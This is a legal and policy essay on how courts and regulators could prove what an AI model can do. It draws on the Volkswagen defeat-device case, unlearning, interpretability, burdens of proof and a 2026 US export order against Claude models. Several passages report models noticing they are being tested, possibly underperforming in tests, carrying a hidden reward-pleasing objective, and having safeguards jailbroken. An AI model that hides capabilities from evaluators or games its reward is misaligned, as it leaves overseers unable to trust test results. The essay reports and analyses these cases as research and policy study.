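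The court interpreted the law and left the facts to the French judges. Still, the case shows that an investigator can prove a lot from behaviour even when the legal definition mentions a mechanism. If a machine reliably changes its behaviour when the test conditions appear, something in it must be responding to them. *VW defeat devices*, by the ICCT, the research group that commissioned the West Virginia tests, describes a seven-step method for detecting suspicious software. The method relies on testing cars because the code is so hard to inspect.

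Knowing how a system works doesn't always settle whether it is legal either. The law firm Sidley notes in *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) that American regulators routinely accept soot and clogging as reasons for using the engine-protection exception. Two courts could therefore agree on exactly how a car's software works and still disagree about whether it was legal.

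### A model has no acoustic condition

Volkswagen's software set a single variable to 1 during a suspected test and to 0 otherwise. An expert could point to that variable, explain what determined its value and list everything it changed. Nobody can do that for Model M's skill at hacking. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety arguments that depend on understanding each component can't fully apply to large neural networks.

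A model might learn something like a defeat device without anyone writing it. Some models can detect when they are being tested. When Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, its output mentioned the testing so often that Apollo couldn't treat the results as reliable evidence of how the model would behave outside tests.

The European definition of a defeat device would be a poor fit for a model that learned during training to perform worse in tests. The Court of Justice described an element of design as an object manufactured to be built into a larger whole. That covers a filter that a developer writes to recognise government testers, but probably not behaviour that a model learned in training. It would also be hard to prove that such behaviour had a "purpose". An AI law would cover both cases better if it applied whenever a model performs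 materially worse in a test than on the same task in ordinary use, whatever the reason.

### Where the mechanism would still help

Behaviour can prove that Model M has a capability, but knowing how the model works would make several disputes easier to settle.

Suppose Model M breaks into a practice network whose solution someone once posted online. It may have worked out the attack or memorized it. Investigators can test the model on a new network, but they may not know how new the problem is to the model, since it can combine memorized pieces of several old solutions. If they could trace the steps inside the model, they could see whether it was following a general method.

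Knowing the mechanism also helps people predict what a system will do in conditions that nobody has tested. The hay fever drug terfenadine passed its trials and went on sale in the US in 1985. Doctors later found that it could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who also took certain antifungals or antibiotics. Those drugs block the enzyme that breaks terfenadine down. Once researchers knew this, they could predict which other drugs would be dangerous with it, without waiting for more patients to die. Anyone who has read Volkswagen's curves can also work out which journeys will produce high emissions. Model M's testers don't know its mechanism, so they have to assume that the next hospital is like the ones they tried.

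A third dispute is over who or what is to blame. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence, which no tailpipe test could have provided, that the parts supplier Bosch wrote the code for both defeat devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat enabled it through their choice of settings.

Testers can learn a lot about a model by swapping parts of the system and comparing the results, and this is probably where a court least needs to know how the model works. In the invented tests of modified models, Model M solved 37 more practice attacks than the comparison model after testers removed both models' refusals, and 49 more when both also had the scaffold. Model M therefore accounts for 37 of those 49 tasks with or without the scaffold. The other 12 come from combining Model M with the scaffold, and it's hard to see what experiment could assign them to either one. Testers can compare expert and novice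 users in the same way.

### Proving that a capability has gone

A developer may want to show that it has removed a capability, to avoid a ban or comply with an order. Low test scores are weak evidence of removal, because a model that still has the capability but no longer shows it can score as low as one that has lost it.

Volkswagen had a similar difficulty after its admission, even though its engineers could read their own code. According to EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*, California rejected the company's first repair plan for its smaller engines in January 2016. American regulators later approved modifications for particular groups of cars, and EPA's *Other Documents and Reports* lists reports for 2017 and 2018 from road tests, the kind of test that had exposed the problem.

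For models, the equivalent is to try to bring the skill back. Deeb and Roger (2024) did this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and then asked about the others, which nobody could guess from the retraining data. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Since the retraining data didn't contain the answers, the information must still have been in the weights.

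A regulator could do the same with Model M by retraining it on attacks against web servers and testing it on attacks against databases. If Model M's database score jumps, but the score of a model that never had the skill doesn't jump after the same retraining, the developer hid the skill rather than removing it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than trying to delete the knowledge afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, whereas models whose knowledge was deleted after training have generally resisted only a few hundred. A developer with good records of its filtering could therefore prove that its model lacked the knowledge. But the filtered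 models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so a scaffold with a search engine might supply what they lacked. It is also much less clear that filtering would work for hacking, which a model can learn from ordinary code.

If retraining fails to restore a capability, someone else might still succeed by trying harder, as with any failed attempt. A court could reasonably accept a claim that nobody could restore the capability for less than $1 million using any published method, but it should be suspicious of a developer who says the capability is gone for good.

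### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and network activity to try to work out how it does things. One of the field's best results concerns a very simple capability. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95.

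The component that handled the 6 and the 9 was also active in text that didn't look like a sum, for instance when the model had to predict the year of a numbered journal volume. That is good evidence that the model hadn't memorised the answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The pathways showed no such step, so a court shouldn't give much weight to a model's own account of how it works.

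This is close to the kind of explanation an investigator would want for Model M, but it covers only a two-digit sum. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It explains one prompt at a time, using a simplified copy of the model that can differ from the original. An attack on a hospital might take the model thousands of steps. Even a perfect explanation of one attack would not show that the model had no other way to break in, so the method can support a claim that a capability exists far better than a claim that it doesn't.

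More elaborate interpretability tools aren't always better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that a popular technique for finding concepts inside a model was worse at spotting harmful requests than a much simpler one. By 2026 some developers were using interpretability to supplement their safety tests and to monitor models as they ran, but it remained unclear how often it beat simpler methods. Lee and colleagues treat mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence, along with test results, field data and expert judgement. That seems about right for courts in the near future. If a regulator has already shown that Model M can hack, a matching finding inside the network would strengthen the case. A developer's statement that researchers looked inside and found nothing would prove very little.

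### The developer's own records

Company records may be more useful to a court than the weights, if the regulator can get them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of access. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, pleasing the flawed scoring systems used in training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data and succeeded, while the fourth could only talk to the model and failed. The experiment tested for a hidden aim rather than a capability, and there was certainly something to find. But one of the methods that succeeded was searching the training data, which doesn't require understanding how a network works.

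Training data can suggest what to test, but it can't show what the model learned. A model trained on a thousand attack programs may still be bad at hacking. Training data is most useful for determining whether a model could have memorised an answer, because investigators can search the data for that answer.

Records of later training can provide stronger evidence. If a developer trained Model M by rewarding successful attacks, its logs may contain the results of hundreds of thousands of attempts, far more than any regulator could afford to run. The developer would struggle to call those tests unrealistic after relying on them to build the product. However, the logs tend to cover earlier versions of the model and tasks it practised repeatedly, so a court would still want some results on new tasks.

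Internal tests are often better than outside ones because the company's staff know how to get the model to perform at its best and can use versions that do not refuse requests. The test results may also show what the company knew, which matters when knowledge is an element of the offence.

A developer's published safety report can serve as an admission. In American courts, a company generally can't use the rule against hearsay to exclude its own statements when the other side offers them as evidence. SB 53 makes such reports somewhat more credible by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

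The case then depends on exactly what the company admitted. Anthropic came close to conceding a capability when it gave Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill as a reason for restricting the model's release. OpenAI conceded only uncertainty in its statement about GPT-5.3-Codex. "High" capability is also OpenAI's own category, so a regulator would still have to show how that category fits the statute's wording.

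Volkswagen's admission also applied to only one legal definition. As the English High Court recounted in *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft & Ors*, the company had accepted that its software was a defeat device under American law and paid a fine of $2.8 billion. But it denied that the software was one under the European definition. The court had to decide that question separately, and in 2020 it ruled against the company.

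Using safety reports this way may lead companies to write vaguer ones. American evidence law already addresses a similar concern. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, an injured person generally can't use the change to prove that the product was defective, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make such changes. Legislators could give voluntary safety reports similar protection, but regulators would then lose some of the best evidence they are likely to get.

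## Who must prove it, and how firmly

Few regulators can expect an admission like Volkswagen's, so most will have to rely on test results. The same result can be enough proof in one kind of proceeding and far too little in another.

Suppose 10% of the models comparable to Model M can substantially help non-experts attack computer systems. A test flags 90% of the models that have this capability and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 comparable models, 100 have the capability, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 45 of the other 900. If the test flags Model M, and nobody knows anything else about the model, the chance that it has the capability is

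90 / (90 + 45) = 2/3, or about 67%.

That is more likely than not, so the regulator meets the ordinary civil standard. It is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt, because one in three flagged models doesn't have the capability. The figure is this low for such an accurate test because models without the capability are nine times as common as models with it, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

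The answer depends heavily on how common the capability was to begin with.

| Comparable models with the capability | Chance after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |

A second positive result would raise the 67% to about 97% if the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. But two tests that use similar practice networks will often make the same mistakes, and then the second result would raise the figure by much less.

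### Why courts don't simply calculate

In *R v Adams* (1996), an English rape case that depended on DNA, the defence taught the jury to use this kind of arithmetic to combine the evidence. The Court of Appeal disapproved because it thought jurors should weigh evidence with common sense and that the formula would confuse them.

A better reason than confusion is that the 10% in the example describes other models, and courts are reluctant to hold someone responsible because of the group they belong to. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The chance that any one spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, but few lawyers think the organiser should win a lawsuit against each of them, including the 499 who paid.

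The parties can also dispute which group to compare the model with. Model M's developer would choose all language models, few of which can hack well. The regulator would choose large models released in the same year, perhaps half of which can. The table shows that this choice alone could move the answer from 15% to 95%.

The error rates are no easier to establish. To learn that a test catches 90% of capable models, someone has to know which models are capable without relying on the test. Doctors can often check a quick test against a biopsy, but there is no comparable check for a model. Testers could train some models to have the skill and others to lack it, though the results might not carry over to a model that picked up the skill unexpectedly.

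The arithmetic is still useful. An expert can tell a court how often a test gives false alarms, and a judge who knows about base rates is less likely to treat a positive result as conclusive.

### Getting the test into evidence

In American federal courts, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear the expert at all. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony

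- will help the jury or judge with specialised knowledge;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Rule-makers added the words "more likely than not" in 2023 because some judges had been leaving doubts about an expert's methods to the jury. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

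A capability evaluation would do better on some questions in this list than on others. Testers can often repeat it, and some have published their methods, but its error rate is usually unknown. Judges don't require a good answer to every question, so they would probably admit a careful test of Model M, which the developer could then challenge in front of the jury. They probably wouldn't admit a bare statement that Model M is "dangerous" from an expert who had chatted with it for an afternoon.

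American administrative hearings don't generally follow the courtroom rules of evidence, so a regulator may rely on a test that a court would exclude.

Proposed Rule 707 addresses a gap in Rule 702. If a lawyer offers a machine's output without an expert to explain it, the judge has no witness whose methods can be examined. The proposal would require such output to meet Rule 702's standards anyway, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published it in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. It isn't in force, and on the usual timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027, because new evidence rules need the approval of the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block them.

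Rule 707 would matter less for Model M's own output than for another AI model's marking of it. A log of Model M breaking into a practice network records the behaviour in dispute, so using it doesn't require trusting the model's judgement. But testers often have a second AI model mark the results. If the regulator offered those marks as proof that an attack worked, without calling an expert, the judge would have to examine the marking model's reliability under the rule.

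### The EU's presumption

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be among the most capable, so the Commission does not have to prove this at the start. The presumption covers Model M, which was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations.

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that the duty to notify can arise before training starts, because developers allocate compute in advance. With the notification, the developer may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

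The developer bears the burden of producing this evidence. The most direct argument is that Model M is less capable than the leading models, supported by benchmark results, or by forecasts if the model doesn't exist yet. The European Commission also advises developers to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 3 × 10^25 has an easier task than one at 10^27. Pointing to good safeguards doesn't work because, in the Commission's view, a capable model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the developer must manage them.

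Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, those duties have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the developer is told of the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate the model later on other grounds. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

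The guidelines also require the arguments to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Article 52 doesn't contain that word, and the guidelines aren't binding, so a developer could argue in court that the Commission is asking for too much. The word appears in the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that very large online platforms are "gatekeepers" with extra duties. ByteDance, then the owner of TikTok, tried to rebut that presumption and lost in the EU's General Court in 2024.

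A presumption like this is reasonable if it is usually right, but it becomes less reasonable as more models pass the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating the threshold. If 40 models were above it and only ten were among the most advanced, the presumption would be wrong three times out of four. Recital 111 of the Act already describes compute as only one of the relevant approximations of capability and says that the threshold should change with the technology.

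No presumption applies to a dangerous model below the threshold, so the Commission has to make the case itself. Hacker and colleagues worry that the threshold misses small systems built deep into critical infrastructure while catching large models that few institutions depend on.

### When the developer has the evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive shifts the burden in private lawsuits. It treats software and AI systems as products, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Claimants must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between the two, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

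Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that only natural persons can claim under the directive. A hospital therefore couldn't claim if a gang used Model M to break into its network. A patient who was injured because doctors couldn't open her records might be able to, but she would have to show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Proving that Model M can hack wouldn't be enough, since security tools are supposed to be able to hack.

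The developer has most of the evidence on that question. If the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose what it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. According to *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026), courts can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing, and can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. It also presumes this if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

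Article 10(4) is the provision most obviously relevant to learned systems. If technical or scientific complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect or a causal link, but she shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The developer can then try to disprove it. Under the directive's preamble, a claimant in an AI case doesn't have to explain the system's characteristics to show that proof is difficult, so the patient can win even if no one explains what the model's weights do.

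"Likely" has no definition, and its effect may differ between countries. A presumption that requires a likely defect may add little where claimants ordinarily have to show only that something is more likely than not. It could decide the case in Germany, where the judge normally has to be convinced.

Many countries also started late. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland still hadn't published a draft on 4 December. These delays matter to the first people harmed because a claimant generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal that would have eased proof in fault-based claims.

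The Future of Life Institute's model bill for American states would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If the relevant records were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case.

### Making the developer show that a model is safe

A licensing law goes further by requiring the developer to get permission before releasing the model. Inconclusive evidence about Model M would therefore block its release, whereas in a prosecution it would lead to an acquittal. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how licensing could work for AI, using the American regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as examples.

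The developer would usually have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues break a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. Model M's developer might claim that the model can't substantially help non-experts break into hospital networks. Its evidence might be that specialists removed the model's refusals, added the best available scaffold and still failed to breach practice networks. The argument would be that non-experts would do no better against real defences than specialists did against weak ones.

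The regulator can challenge any of the three. The specialists may have given up too early, or the practice networks may have been harder to break into than a neglected hospital's. Writing the argument down at least shows where it could fail. Aircraft engineers can base much of their argument on the design, and that argument stays valid until the design changes. An AI developer has no such design to rely on, and Lee and colleagues add that when a company builds on someone else's model, that model may change without notice. A safety case for Model M would therefore need an expiry date and a list of changes that require a new case.

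Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps only if somebody competent reads the safety case and is willing to refuse permission.

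### Acting because nobody can rule it out

Precautionary classification treats a model as dangerous until tests rule the danger out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections. It had clearly ruled out that earlier models crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It decided it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model crossed the threshold. In one small trial, people had written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the plans of those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the plans of those with only the internet. Anthropic added filters aimed at such weapons and made the model's weights harder to steal, but it still sold the model. OpenAI later reasoned in much the same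 way about GPT-5.3-Codex.

A government would need a better reason than "we can't rule it out" to impose such measures, because that is true of almost any model. Even in the worked example, a negative test leaves a 1.2% chance that the model has the capability.

European courts have ruled on how much evidence precaution requires. In 1998 the EU banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it might help bacteria become resistant to medicines for people. The manufacturer, Pfizer, objected that nobody had proved the link. The court upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), holding that authorities needn't wait for conclusive proof but can't act on a purely hypothetical risk. Under that standard, a positive result with a 67% chance of being right would surely justify some precautions, though a general worry that large models might surprise people probably wouldn't.

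### When a court reviews the regulator

If the regulator rules against Model M, the developer can ask a court to overturn the finding. American courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. If the law concerned *added* risk, a regulator could have trouble defending a finding that relied on Model M's 63 successes with a scaffold and never mentioned that a free rival did equally well.

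Judges defer more to agencies on difficult science. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), which concerned nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science within its own expertise. A court would therefore be unlikely to second-guess the choice of practice networks. But since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. Whether adding a scaffold counts as "modifying" Model M is a question of law, so the regulator's expertise counts for much less than it would on a question of fact, such as how many networks the model breached.

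*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives an example from energy law. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers thought anything above one horsepower was too big. A court upheld the department in 2011 because its reading was reasonable. Today the judges would have to decide for themselves which reading was better.

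European judges look for a "manifest error" in complex technical assessments, but they still check the evidence. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that this includes checking whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. A regulator that had lost the logs of its own tests would struggle to defend its decision in either system.

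### If the model counts as speech

American regulators face a further obstacle because the First Amendment may protect some of what they want to block. Courts strongly disfavour "prior restraints", government orders that stop speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before a court could block it. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

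Courts allow licensing, a milder form of prior restraint, if the standards are clear, the decision is quick, and a court can review it. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the government must also bear the burden of proving that it may refuse permission. This conflicts directly with a safety case, which puts the burden on the developer.

So it matters whether releasing a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a model, and training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to exchange ideas. The Supreme Court hasn't decided these questions. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

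Even if the law restricts speech, the government can win. If a restriction doesn't depend on what the speech is about, the government has to show that the restriction serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. Such rules are also exempt from the *Freedman* burden. Courts have often treated limits on software this way, reasoning that the law was aimed at what the code does. That reasoning fits a test of whether Model M can break into a network quite well. A rule against explaining how to make a pathogen is harder to defend because it singles out a topic. The government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

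Mark and Scher take encouragement from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups. The government didn't have to show that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. But those groups had a record of violence. A regulator who blocks an untested model because of what it might do has less evidence to show a judge than a regulator who has logs of successful attacks.

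### The cost of being wrong

A regulator can wrongly restrict a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Let *C* be the cost of wrongly restricting a model and *D* the cost of missing a dangerous one. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

If restricting a harmless model is as bad as missing a dangerous one, the threshold of proof is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. The criminal law maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91%. If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the threshold is below 5%.

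With the test from the worked example, restricting every flagged model would wrongly restrict 45 of the 1,000 models and miss ten dangerous ones. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a wrongful restriction, that is much better than restricting none of the models or all of them. But if it is more than about 86 times as bad, restricting all 1,000 is best under the formula, and the test no longer affects the decision. People who think AI could kill everyone can easily justify a ratio that high, while people who expect nothing worse than a week of costly disruption at a hospital cannot. No capability evaluation can settle that disagreement, so a legislature should decide how to weigh the two mistakes instead of leaving it to each tribunal.

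The harm from a wrong decision also depends on what the restriction does. A wrongful ban on Model M could leave hospitals without a tool for finding their own security flaws, and some might be attacked as a result. A wrongful order to guard its weights better would mostly cost money. Missing a danger is worse if the developer plans to publish the weights, because it can't take them back.

The law could therefore require less proof when the restriction is mild or temporary. A 67% chance seems enough to delay the release of weights for a month while somebody runs better tests. The delay should end automatically unless the regulator produces stronger evidence, because models go out of date so quickly that a long enough delay amounts to a ban.

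## The June 2026 export order against two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from all customers worldwide because of an export order in a letter from the US Commerce Department. The department eased the order two weeks later and then lifted it, and never had to prove anything about the models in court.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use such models to find and fix software flaws.

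Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but added that he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models, including those of other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

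At about 1 p.m. the next day, according to someone at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term covers roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models.

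### A licence requirement in a private letter

Exporters normally learn what needs a licence from published rules. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can also send a company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign customer.

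Lutnick cited two provisions. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22, BIS may require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to a military-intelligence use there. The rule is based on who might get the item and what they would do with it, so it resembles the purpose-based definitions in weapons treaties. It doesn't mention any level of capability. Officials must also start from a presumption of refusal, so Anthropic could not have expected to get a licence easily.

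The listed countries don't include Canada or France, so it isn't obvious why a rule about those countries should stop a Canadian from using Fable 5. Commerce could reply that a Russian officer can open an account from anywhere, and that this is what "diversion" means. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that public information about the models' hacking skills gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

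The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), requires Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as informing one person that a licence is necessary. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

The text on FindLaw limits the power to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and other agencies to consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, whether controls would hold back American developers, and whether controls would stop the technology from spreading. The agencies must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

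At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He explained that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). This is a fair answer for section 744.22, which lets BIS inform a company individually. It works less well for section 4817, unless an earlier process had already identified models like these as an emerging technology. Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick about the missing process on 18 June, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published.

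### Is using a model an export?

If an engineer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the weights stay on the servers that run the model, and only an answer reaches Toronto. Whether Anthropic has exported anything is disputed.

BIS used to think that a company did not export software by letting people use it remotely, as long as they received no technology or source code. It took this view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control. That suggests legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although legislatures sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

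Commerce relies on the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the release counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model involves no such release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology doesn't count as a release.

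Commerce could reply in two ways. One is to argue that access to a model allows distillation, the training of another model on its answers. Anthropic has often complained that foreign laboratories do this to Claude, so it could not easily deny that access can transfer capability. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Under export rules, giving a foreign national a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though skilled people can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

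The other reply is that the answers themselves are exports. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this definition arguably covers an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including their help with recipes and tax returns, and named no controlled item that their answers would help build or use.

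Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export control, because sending them abroad looks much like sending a machine. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. Even if the rule's control on weights had still been in force, it would not have applied to the engineer in Toronto. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including, as Rozenshtein notes, some of the people who might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

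Export law covers transfers of things and knowledge between people. An AI company's customer can use a capability without receiving either. The government's concern about remote access was reasonable, because an attack on a hospital does the same harm wherever the weights are, but its reading of existing law was strained. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, had called the legal framework plausible on its face.

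### What the evidence was

The two sides disagreed about whether the public could use the underlying model's hacking ability through Fable 5. Nobody disputed that the model had this ability. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Lutnick's letter doesn't help settle this. According to Bloomberg, Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Gizmodo notes that the letter didn't mention cybersecurity or Jassy's conversation with officials. It repeated the regulation's phrase about an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, but didn't name a foreign intelligence service or describe how one would get the model.

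David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account from the administration's side in a post on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks claimed that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking skills of Mythos. He wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the control when Amodei refused. Politico reported that officials felt Amazon's findings gave them "proof", according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

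Anthropic denied most of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same night, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said it had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It also said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and had found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Someone close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

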